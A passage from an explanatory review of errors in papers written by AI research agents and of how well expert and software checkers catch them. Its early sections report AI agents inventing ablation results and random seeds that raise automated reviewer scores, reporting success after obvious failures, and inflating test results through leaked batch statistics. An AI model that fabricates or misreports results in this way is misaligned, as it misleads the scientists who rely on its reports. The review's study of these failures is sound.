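Giving the agent better records helped more. The researchers supplied the results as structured files, with a detailed description of each setting beside its outcome. They also had software convert the ablation results directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. As in the reconstruction experiment, fuller information probably left the agent with fewer gaps to fill. But Miyai and colleagues do not report how many inventions each remedy prevented, and the drafts they reviewed came from a system that already used both remedies.

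A summary can also mislead if a model wrote it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four machine-learning papers, and only one was completed. The models kept reporting success after obvious failures, which Trehan and Chopra traced to agents judging an experiment by an earlier agent's report instead of the raw logs. A file of settings and values is safer than a prose report, but a human checker should check the logs in either case.

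### Better scores for worse drafts

The researchers scored all 18 drafts with DeepReviewer, a language model that rates papers from 1 to 10. The LoCoOp draft they chose scored 6. Two drafts they passed over scored 6.25 and 6.50, but when the researchers read them, they found more hallucinated numbers and claims than in the chosen draft. Two drafts are too few to establish a pattern, and there are no counts of the hallucinations. But the invented ablations show how hallucinations could raise a score, since a reviewer program gives higher scores to papers that look thorough and has no way to check whether the experiments were run.

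The invented seeds would have had the same advantage. The group had submitted an earlier version of the LoCoOp paper to Agents4Science, a conference with AI reviewers, and two of the three reviewers criticised it for relying on single runs. The later draft would have escaped that criticism. (Nothing suggests that the criticism caused the invention.)

Human reviewers who have only the paper are in the same position. They can notice a missing comparison in a figure or look up a citation, but they can't check the number of runs or the settings of an ablation, because their only evidence for these is the text they are checking.

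Access to the files does not guarantee that a writing agent will catch invented details. Jr. AI Scientist had its agent compare each draft with the code and the result summaries three times, with explicit instructions to look for falsification, and the invented seeds remained. The order of the steps may be part of the reason. The researchers list the revision for the reviewer programs as the last step of each round, so anything invented during that step in the third round would not be checked again.

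Reviewer programs had missed wrong results in older systems as well. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested Sakana's first system with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Of twelve research ideas, five failed because of coding errors and seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The system also set out to compare four values of a parameter but left it at 2 throughout. It did not rerun the standard method for comparison, which gave the new method an apparent advantage that its design rules out. The system's own reviewer program recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, mostly on reasonable grounds, such as the use of a single small dataset, but it missed the serious faults.

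### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

Beel and colleagues counted incorrect and hallucinated numbers together. The distinction matters because an author has to delete an invented result but may only need to correct the description of a misattributed number, like the 92.1% in the LoCoOp draft. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately.

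*Into the Unknown* is a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to the same 15 scientific papers. It keeps nearly everything the agents produced, including code, logs and result files. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and 21 passed its integrity check. Of these, 11 came from OpenAI's astra-6, 6 from its sol-5.6 and 4 from Anthropic's opus-5.5. The other six agents had no passes.

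Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. The paper disagreed with the code in 52% of cases, and its numbers could not be traced in 38%. Signs of open cheating, such as results written directly into the code, appeared in about 1%. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when 320 were logged, and another reported ten seeds when nine had run. The rate of code mismatches was 0% for astra-6, 16% for sol-5.6, 28% for opus-5.5 and between 56% and 84% for the other agents.

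Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's files. The researchers excluded 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211 numbers, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 were misattributed because they appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 had no supporting source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that software had already traced, so the researchers reweighted it. After reweighting, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

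| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different ablation |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline |
| An average over three seeds | The result of one seed, or a different kind of error |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

The last row shows a weakness in the 81%. In files this large, numbers often match by coincidence. The researchers also searched for altered versions of the reported numbers, which were wrong by construction, and 88% of them matched something. An invented number would therefore usually be counted as misattributed, and pure invention would produce a split of about 47 to 6. The other rows are better evidence of misattribution, because a baseline result reported under the new method's name looks like a mix-up. Only a few matches were to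 unrelated lines, although the annotators saw the closest matches first, which makes coincidences look more related than they are. Misattribution clearly happens, but its true share may be well below four in five.

A checker who finds a number in the files has proved almost nothing. In the hand-labelled samples, this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the label on the matching entry. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. But once the sample was reweighted, it certified only about a quarter of all numbers. Most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate is no sign of an error.

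Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. It was more useful as a second opinion. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, there were 52 that both the program and the model accepted, and 51 of those were correct.

A correctly labelled number can still come from a faulty experiment. While developing Jr. AI Scientist, Miyai and colleagues often saw this in the work on GL-MCM. Test programs in that field process images in batches that contain either only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The agent wrote code that adjusted the scores using statistics from the whole batch. Because those statistics differ between the two kinds of batch, they revealed part of the answer and inflated the results. Such a result would match the log, and an honest description of it would match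 the code. The researchers recognised the mistake because they knew how the field arranges its test data.

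## Experts check 102 statements from Kosmos reports

Kosmos is an AI research agent that Edison Scientific released in November 2025. It attaches a source to every statement in its reports, which should make invented experiments much easier to catch.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works in cycles of up to ten tasks. Data-analysis agents write and run code in Jupyter notebooks (files that keep a program together with its output), while literature agents find and read papers. Kosmos keeps summaries of the results in a shared store, called a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and runs 166 analyses. It then writes up its main findings, and each statement has a provenance link to the file, passage or program that supports it.

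In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) call the reports "fully auditable" and say their conclusions are 79.4% accurate. The figure comes from the technical report, also titled *Kosmos*, in which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how experts checked 102 statements.

### How the experts judged

The statements were a random sample from three reports that the researchers considered representative. Some came from a data analysis, some from the literature, and some combined results into an interpretation. The experts had to determine for themselves whether each statement was correct. They had the report as a PDF for context but were instructed not to follow its links or use the linked material as evidence.

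| Kind of statement | What the expert did | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same dataset | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Combined | Judged whether it was a reasonable inference from the report | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues give only the percentages and the total of 102. The counts in the table are inferred from these and are the only whole numbers that fit.

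The rules were fairly lenient. A repeated analysis could give different numbers as long as it supported the central idea, and a literature statement could pass if some parts had support and others were inconclusive. Experts could also answer "unsure", but if the wording was the reason, the researchers clarified the statement and asked for a definite verdict. They do not report how often this happened.

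They describe the judges as independent scientists with relevant expertise, but don't say how many there were or whether any two judged the same statement. Experts make mistakes too, and without second opinions no one can estimate how many of the 102 verdicts are wrong. One expert supported a statement about a peptide by citing evidence from "multiple experimental models", but listed the same paper twice.

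The sample is also small. If the statements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 71% to 86% for the overall figure and 36% to 77% for the combined statements. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all the statements come from three reports. Still, the gap between the combined statements and the rest is too wide to confidently attribute to chance.

The experts judged an average of 34 statements per report, and about seven of them failed. The full set of findings from one run contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each. At the same rate, 15 to 21 of the run's claims would fail.

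### Why combined statements fail most

A combined statement depends on several underlying results, but the experts had instructions to assume that the context was correct and to judge only the inference. Errors in those results therefore do not explain the 57.9%, which measures only the last step.

In one study, researchers activated certain neurons in two groups of mice, letting one group cool down and keeping the other warm. A control group had no activation. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up a slightly larger share of one type of membrane fat in the cooled mice (31.0%) than in the warm ones (30.0%). It concluded that this shift was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The expert rejected the conclusion, partly because the control mice were in between, at 30.6%, and partly because such a small change might have no protective effect. The expert added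 that more detailed data might support the conclusion. "Refuted" here means that the statement claimed more than the data supported, not that it was false.

A combined statement from the same study passed. Two substances rose together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons. The expert agreed because the warm mice had the same neurons activated, so the experiment's design ruled out the main alternative explanation.

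Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically important ones, and their evaluators also noticed that it tended to make excessively strong claims. The task may add to these problems, because a number in a data-analysis statement has to match the notebook, but no file contains the right wording for a conclusion that combines findings from a notebook and a paper.

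One of the discoveries they present has this problem. Kosmos found genetic evidence that an enzyme, SOD2, may protect the heart from scarring, and a separate analysis by people gave nearly the same result. Kosmos then proposed that a particular DNA variant affects the enzyme by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches to the gene's messenger RNA. Earlier research shows that miR-222 attaches to this messenger RNA, and the variant lies in the relevant region. But the databases that predict attachment sites list none at that position, so the claim that the variant disrupts one has no source.

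The experts took the context as given, so the share of combined statements that are sound from start to finish is probably below 57.9%. Suppose each one rests on one data result and one literature finding, which fail independently at the measured rates. Both would be correct 70% of the time, and the whole argument would be sound about 41% of the time. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that 79.4% is a poor estimate of the accuracy of what most readers would call a report's conclusions, because most of the 102 statements were single results leading up to a conclusion.

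### Why a link does not make a sentence true

The source behind a provenance link can be wrong, as it was for a statement about the warm mice. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between the share of polyunsaturated fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. When an expert repeated the analysis, the correlation was weak and not significant (p ≈ 0.3). The agent seemed to have mixed up some of the mice's values. The sentence would presumably still match its notebook, as with Jr. AI Scientist's inflated results on GL-MCM.

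A source can also support only part of a sentence. According to one Kosmos statement, carnosine has "specialized roles" in the cell membrane, binding metals and removing certain products of fat breakdown other than aldehydes. The expert confirmed that carnosine binds metals. But carnosine dissolves in water, so a special role inside the membrane is doubtful, and the products it is known to remove are aldehydes. A reader who checked the statement against a paper on carnosine and metals could easily accept all of it.

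*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, a 2026 study of several research agents, describes two claims that both the automated audit and the human one labelled unverifiable. The auditors traced the first, about an earlier system called MACLA, to a summary that the agent itself had stored. The record contained no abstract or full text of the MACLA paper, so the only support for one piece of generated text was another. The second claim was that earlier methods had not tested a certain point. The agent's archive had the abstracts of four related papers, but an abstract that doesn't mention a test can't show that nobody ran it.

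In the Kosmos check, a literature statement passed if an expert found support for it in another paper, even if the paper Kosmos cited was irrelevant. The 82.1% is therefore the rate of true statements. The check did not measure how often the cited papers supported the statements, and that rate could be higher or lower.

### Hours to check, months saved

Mitchener and colleagues estimate the work in a Kosmos run at 2 hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each paper. At the same rates, if every statement needs its own analysis or paper, checking would take roughly 110 hours for the 55 data-analysis statements and 7 hours for the 28 literature statements. That is 117 hours for the three reports, or 39 hours each, about one working week. This total excludes the 19 combined statements, for which there is no rate.

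Checking a full set of 75 to 100 claims with the same mix would take 86 to 115 hours. It could take less, because statements share sources. The 25 claims in a narrative rest on only eight or nine agent tasks, so repeating every task behind three or four narratives would take at most 72 hours. But the total could also be higher, because the 15 minutes covers only reading a paper, and the experts had to find one first.

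The company claims that a run does six months of a scientist's work. The exact figure is 6.14 months, or about 1,070 hours at 174 working hours a month. If that is right, checking every data and literature claim would take roughly a tenth of the time saved, so it is well worth doing.

The six-month figure is much less certain than the cost of checking, though. Seven scientists who had tried Kosmos estimated how long their own groups would have needed to reach the same findings, and six months is the average of their answers. They were asked for calendar time and, separately, how many people would work on the project, but a calendar month rarely means 174 hours of work on one project. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect". As support, they point to three findings that people had made before the Kosmos runs, each after about four months of work, but they don't know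 how much of that time went into the findings.

A second estimate is based on the work Kosmos did and doesn't require asking anyone. At the researchers' own rates, 166 analyses would take 332 hours and reading 1,500 papers would take 375, for a total of 4.1 months. This total includes dead ends, and Rodriques and Hinks write that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes". More than half of the total is reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full for one project. A scientist who could reach the same findings with a tenth of the reading and half the analyses would need about 200 hours. Checking a full set of claims could then take around half as long as doing the work.

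### Three hypotheses in radiation biology

The 102 statements came from reports that the developers chose. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data about radiation and cancer. They rebuilt each analysis and then checked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos had picked.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that coordinates the reaction to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 75.6% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat count this hypothesis as false, but "unsupported" would be safer because four cell lines could hardly show a relationship either way. They can be ranked in only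 24 ways, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in twelve. The real mistake was presenting a finding from so little data.

The second hypothesis concerned two genes in 16 breast cancer cell lines. The activity of one gene, CDO1, before radiation predicted how strongly a group of other genes switched on afterwards, with a correlation of 0.70. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well, which made CDO1 the clear success of the test. The other gene, OGT, had a correlation of 0.23 with its own group of genes, and about a third of random genes matched that. The CDO1 result still needs confirmation on new data, because the test used the dataset in which Kosmos had found the gene. If Kosmos compared many genes before choosing CDO1, its high rank is partly a result of that search.

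The third was a set of 12 genes meant to predict how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment. In a group of 248 patients, it correctly predicted whose cancer would return first in 61.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene sets did better. But 37% of random sets showed at least as large a difference in risk between patients with high and low scores. Nusrat and Nusrat reached no conclusion about this set.

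Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they add a kind of check that neither a link nor a repeated calculation provides. Someone could rerun the analysis for OGT, get 0.23 again, and still not know that a third of all genes do as well. Nusrat and Nusrat also warn that Kosmos surrounds weak results with fluent biological explanations, which make comparison with other genes seem unnecessary.

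### Accuracy since November 2025

Edison has since replaced the system that the experts checked. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call the old system "Legacy Kosmos" and describe a new version built around an agent that writes code and takes feedback while it works. They give no accuracy figure for the new version's statements.

The company's other figures don't supply the missing information. Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* puts expert agreement with its agents' data analyses "above 75%". *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) advertises "80% reproducibility" but reports no new check. If this is the old 79.4% rounded up, "reproducibility" is the wrong word, because the experts tried to reproduce only the data-analysis statements.

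*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) is a newer test of general-purpose models on a related task. It gave agents the raw data and an analysis plan from 20 published biology studies and compared their output files with the published ones. The best model in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. By October, Gemini 4 Argon led the rankings on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) results page with 52.3%. These scores are not comparable with the 79.4% for Kosmos, since a file that an agent never produced counts the same as a wrong one, and Kosmos is not in the rankings. But the pattern is similar to the one in the Kosmos reports. The 13 models in the August test averaged 30% on files made directly from the raw data and 24% on files that needed three or more steps of analysis.

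## How often expert checkers are wrong: the DeepFact experiment

The 79.4% accuracy figure for Kosmos rests on expert verdicts, and nobody measured how often those experts were wrong. To measure that, researchers have to hide claims whose correct answers they already know among the claims the experts check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with experts checking AI-written research reports. Without assistance, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

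The reports came from "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long answers with citations. The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. Three systems, one each from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered two questions each, and the expert picked the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, three per expert, so there were presumably only five experts.

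For each report, the expert labelled about 40 sentences as supported by published research, contradicted by it or inconclusive. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported. In choosing the sentences, Huang and colleagues favoured those that were important to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged. The experts knew that the set contained hidden tests and that they had to pass these to receive their full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour.

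### Errors planted in real sentences

Of the 621 sentences in the test set, 143 had known answers. The researchers made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports, using kinds of error they had seen deep research systems make:

- In a passage on antibiotic resistance in farm soils, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got the credit for the other's finding.
- They changed the share of soil bacteria with a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300.
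- A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. The altered sentence made it the "primary factor".

This method takes little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change introduced an error. For the other 23 claims, which were true, they chose cited sentences that made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model compared each sentence with its source, and then a person did.

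About a month after the labelling, the experts saw the hidden claims again, this time with an explanation of how the researchers had made them. They agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so a faulty answer key is unlikely to explain the low score, although people tend to agree that something is an error when they have just been told how it was planted. A bigger concern is that in two of the three examples in the appendix, the original sentence links to its source but the altered one does not. If the experts saw the sentences in that form, they had to find the source themselves, which an author checking an ordinary citation does not have to do.

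### What a score of 60.8% means

A score of 60.8% is 87 correct answers out of 143. Tossing a coin would have scored about 50%, marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, and marking every claim as supported would have scored 16%. The experts did not know what share of the claims was unsupported. Only 27.0% of the unaltered sentences were unsupported, so it was reasonable to expect most sentences to be true.

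For an author, the share of planted errors that the experts caught is more useful than the overall score. Huang and colleagues don't report it, but it must lie between 53% and 73%. The lower limit assumes that the experts got all 23 true claims right, which means they caught 64 of the 120 errors. The upper limit assumes that they got all the true claims wrong, which is hardly credible, and caught 87 errors. The true claims were narrow and fairly easy to confirm, so the real figure is probably close to the lower limit. An expert like these could therefore check the whole text and still leave over 40% of the errors in it.

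DeepFact does not break the results down by kind of error either, so the experts may have been better at catching wrong numbers than swapped citations, or the reverse. The sentence with swapped citations could mislead an expert because both papers exist and both findings are real, so someone who knows the field will recognise everything in it. The experts also reported high confidence in their labels, so an expert's confidence in a label is little assurance that it is correct.

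The DeepFact team attributes the experts' errors to the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of expertise (*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Northwest Quantum Nexus). That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of non-experts, so it cannot show how much expertise helped.

### Time and attention

Time limited the check, although Huang and colleagues mention no fixed deadline. In a pilot, they found that one difficult claim could take hours to check and that a report could contain hundreds of claims. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, including work on another 323 claims from computer science. On the test set, 65.5% of the effort went into the first round of labelling. That round took roughly 17 to 25 minutes per sentence, depending on how the hours were divided between the two sets. In that time, an expert can read the relevant parts of a paper or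 two but can't search the literature.

Annotators in the pilot also got worse as the session went on, after concentrating well on the first several claims. An author who checks a draft from start to finish in one sitting will be tired by the experiments section, which is one of the two sections where Miyai and colleagues found most of the errors.

Checking can go much faster when the evidence is already at hand. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked about 8,800 small items against relevant web pages they had been given, at 10 to 20 seconds each. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.83), but both may have missed the same errors. In the DeepFact pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Claims with known answers, hidden among the others,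 can reveal this problem.

### Labels that stay open to challenge

Developers use expert labels to test checking software, and if a label is wrong, they penalise software that gets the claim right. Huang and colleagues therefore propose treating labels as provisional, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A checking agent judges every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
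3. An auditor, in this case the original expert, compares this with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the agent has the stronger case.
4. The researchers score the agent against the updated labels.

The experts completed three such rounds with progressively stronger agents. The first agent was SmolAgents, a general search agent running on GPT-4.1. The other two were versions of the team's own DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86% and then to 90.9%. The number of claims needing expert work fell from 621 to 361, 247 and 182, so the three audits together took about half as long as the first labelling.

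Huang and colleagues also report how the verdicts changed in the first audit. They give percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

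The agent alone labeled 104 claims correctly, the experts alone 87, and the experts after the audit 115. The experts improved mainly because the agent helped them correct 32 mistakes. They also rejected 19 of the agent's 23 challenges to correct labels.

The experiment had no group of experts who checked a second time without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. By the last round, the experts had also had several chances to become familiar with the reports.

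### Whether this is still human checking

The experts clearly contributed to the first audit. They made the decisions, and their final labels were more accurate than the agent's. Their contribution is harder to see in later rounds, when the agents were stronger. Huang and colleagues also had agents audit each other, and in every pairing the result was more accurate than the audited agent alone. The researchers plan to leave most future updates to agents and to bring in experts periodically to recalibrate the labels.

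In the first round, experts had to look for evidence about every sentence, but in an audit they mostly judge disputes that someone else has started. If the agent and the expert both accept a false claim, there is no dispute to judge. This happened with the 16 claims in the last row of the table, and none of them improved. An author who checks only the sentences that software has flagged will miss errors in the same way.

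Stronger agents should leave fewer of these shared mistakes, but some kinds may persist. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. People who check sentence by sentence could easily miss these too, because the missing information isn't in any sentence they check.

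### Automation bias

The experts in DeepFact rarely deferred to the agent when it was wrong, but people often do defer to automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Researchers found it in aviation and system monitoring long before chatbots. Users followed a system's wrong advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. They may miss the signs of an error or think the machine's judgment is better than their own.

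Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a sentence in a draft can also take extra work, such as finding a new source or repeating an analysis, while accepting it takes none.

People become more cautious when they see a tool fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They then asked how much each person would pay to use the tool for a chance to win 50 cents. People who had seen one failure offered 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five offered 21. But a wrong number in a fluent sentence is harder to recognise than a badly drawn diagram,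 so an author can read many faulty drafts without becoming more careful.

### A PDF, three passages or an explanation

Software can help a checker by finding the evidence or by giving an opinion about it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared these two kinds of help. They asked 162 adults in the United States to judge 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about endangered animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong, because the researchers had also asked the model for plausible but incorrect versions.

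The participants were in three groups of 54. One had the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
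| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The approximate row follows from the two rows above it and the 30% share of wrong answers. The group with explanations caught far fewer errors than the others. Irons and colleagues give the difference as d = 1.18 compared with the PDF and d = 1.78 compared with the passages. (Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.)

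This effect does not show up in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly among the three groups. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, so they were right about almost all the correct answers, which made up 70% of the total. They were also as confident as the others. A test of a checking tool that reports only overall accuracy could therefore miss the tool's most important fault.

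The harm was greatest for answers that summarised a finding or combined several points, where the explanation group accepted many more answers than the PDF group (d = 1.46). This is a problem for anyone checking a scientific draft, because the Kosmos statements that combined several results were also the least reliable. For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of help made little difference to accuracy.

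The design probably makes explanations look worse than they should. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that model to justify the answer it was given, though its output sometimes included objections. Participants in this group couldn't check the explanations because they had no access to the article. They were also members of the public doing a 17-minute task, with no stake in the result.

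These differences may explain why explanations helped in DeepFact. Those experts had already reached their own verdict, they could look up the literature, and the agent's reasoning mattered mainly when it disagreed with them. An author could likewise use software to find the passage, decide whether it supports the sentence, and only then read the model's opinion. Neither experiment tested this order directly, but the passages seem a safe choice, since people worked faster with them than with the PDF and caught at least as many errors.

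### Doctors who edited flawed drafts

Authors usually edit a draft while they check it. A simulation with doctors comes closer to this situation, although it did not involve scientific writing. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

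On average, the doctors missed the problem in two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study. Only one doctor fixed all four flawed drafts. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) missed the problem. So for any one draft, 20% to 40% of the doctors made edits but left the problem in, which makes visible edits poor evidence that someone has checked a draft.

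The sample is small, and the doctors did not write any replies from scratch for comparison, so the simulation cannot show whether the drafts made them less careful than usual. A scientist with weeks to revise a paper should do better than a doctor answering 18 messages. But the simulation shows that professional knowledge alone is not enough to catch errors in a short text.

### Whether authors know better

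An author could reply that most of these people were checking statements about someone else's work, and that authors should notice errors about their own study that an outsider would miss. This is a strong argument for claims about what the team did. Someone who ran an experiment once will probably notice if the draft reports three runs, and can confirm the correct number in a minute.

The DeepFact pilot offers some support for the idea that checkers do better when they are closer to the work. When specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on how models retrieve documents, or the other way round, they were often slower and made more errors, although both topics belong to the same field. One result for clinical notes, which doctors often check after taking part in the conversation, is also encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology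 in health care, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. But those notes came from speech recognition, whose mistakes are often easier to spot than a language model's, and the review warns that omissions remain hard to notice.

The argument is weaker for claims about other people's research. The medical researchers whose papers Baethge and Jergas studied also knew their own work, but about one in six of their quotations was still wrong. The Tokyo group missed a wrong source for ImageNet in a draft that extended the group's own method. Researchers can know their own study well without knowing what a cited paper says, and familiarity with the field may tempt them not to check.

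Seniority also doesn't make up for distance from the work. Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students partly because faculty members in their pilot were often less attuned to fine details. If a professor approves a laboratory's final text, the student who ran the analysis should check the methods section first.

It isn't known how much better authors are at checking. Apparently nobody has tested the people who did the studies by planting errors in generated drafts, as Huang and colleagues did with outside experts. And when an AI research agent has done the work, the author has no memory of the experiment to draw on.

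## What checking one paper costs in time, edits and money

In 2026, the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted a paper first drafted by an AI research agent, which also ran experiments and made the plots. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers checked and edited the draft before submitting it. They knew the work better than an outside expert would, because they had chosen the question, set the rules for a valid experiment and prepared some of the tests.

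The paper extends Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation (the standard method, which passes corrections backwards layer by layer). The researchers checked the code against the hypotheses it was meant to test, and the tables and figures against the code's output. They also looked up every reference to see whether the work existed and supported the sentence that cited it.

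### What the researchers changed

The draft claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation on tests where the two had performed about equally. The researchers changed this to "performs on par with" and added statistical analyses. They removed several citations that did not support their sentences and added important references that the agent had left out, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which is available only on an archived web page.

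After ALIFE accepted the paper, they revised it again for publication.

| | Before submission | After the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted | 664 (17.5%) | 1,329 (32.8%) |
| Words deleted | 405 (10.7%) | 630 (15.6%) |
| Corrections | An overstated comparison, unsupported citations | The context of the Error Diffusion citation, claims about earlier results, misleading uses of "gradient" |
| Additions | Statistical analyses, missing references, better writing in several sections | New results, fuller explanations |

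The percentages are relative to the length of the text before each revision, which was about 3,800 words for the agent's draft and 4,050 for the submitted paper.

The second revision was larger partly because reviewers asked for changes, so its size doesn't show that the first check missed most of the errors. One reviewer wanted clearer notation and more technical detail, and another wanted more intuition about how the method updates a network and comparisons with other methods. People who write their own first drafts get the same requests, so these changes are not a cost of checking generated text. The corrections in the last column are such a cost, and they fixed errors that remained after people who knew the project had checked every reference.

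The word counts combine corrections with additions, and they are a poor measure of how serious a correction was. Changing "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" removes two words and adds four, but it withdraws a finding. Rewriting a dull paragraph about future work could easily add or remove a hundred words.

Edit counts also depend on the editor. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people with computer science backgrounds three abstracts each to prepare for an imaginary conference, with a bonus if reviewers accepted their version. Some abstracts came from published papers and others from GPT-4o. When participants did not know the source, they changed an average of 245 characters in a GPT-4o abstract and 310 in a human one. They found the generated abstracts more readable and edited less when an abstract read well. Participants with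 doctorates, however, changed the generated abstracts more than the human ones.

Participants did not edit the abstract more when they were told that a model had written it. Their edits averaged 210 characters, not significantly different from the 245 when they were not told. They were trying to get the abstract accepted, so the experiment does not show how many errors they would have caught. But it does mean that light editing is weak evidence that a draft is accurate, since the draft may just have been easy to read.

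### Reviewing with and without a machine report

The ALIFE figures are in words, so they don't show how long checking takes. The best experiment on timing is in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program of the same name. The program, run here with GPT-5.5, splits a paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the paper's own derivations and experiments, and its code. Its report marks each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links to the evidence.

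Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers, mostly from machine learning. Three different students reviewed each paper, one working alone, one with a report from the coding agent Codex and one with a report from FactReview. The review times run from opening the paper to submitting the review. They include reading the report and checking its evidence, but not generating the report, which the software did in advance.

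| | No report | Codex report | FactReview report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per paper | 95.6 | 33.7 | 24.8 |
| Reference issues found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

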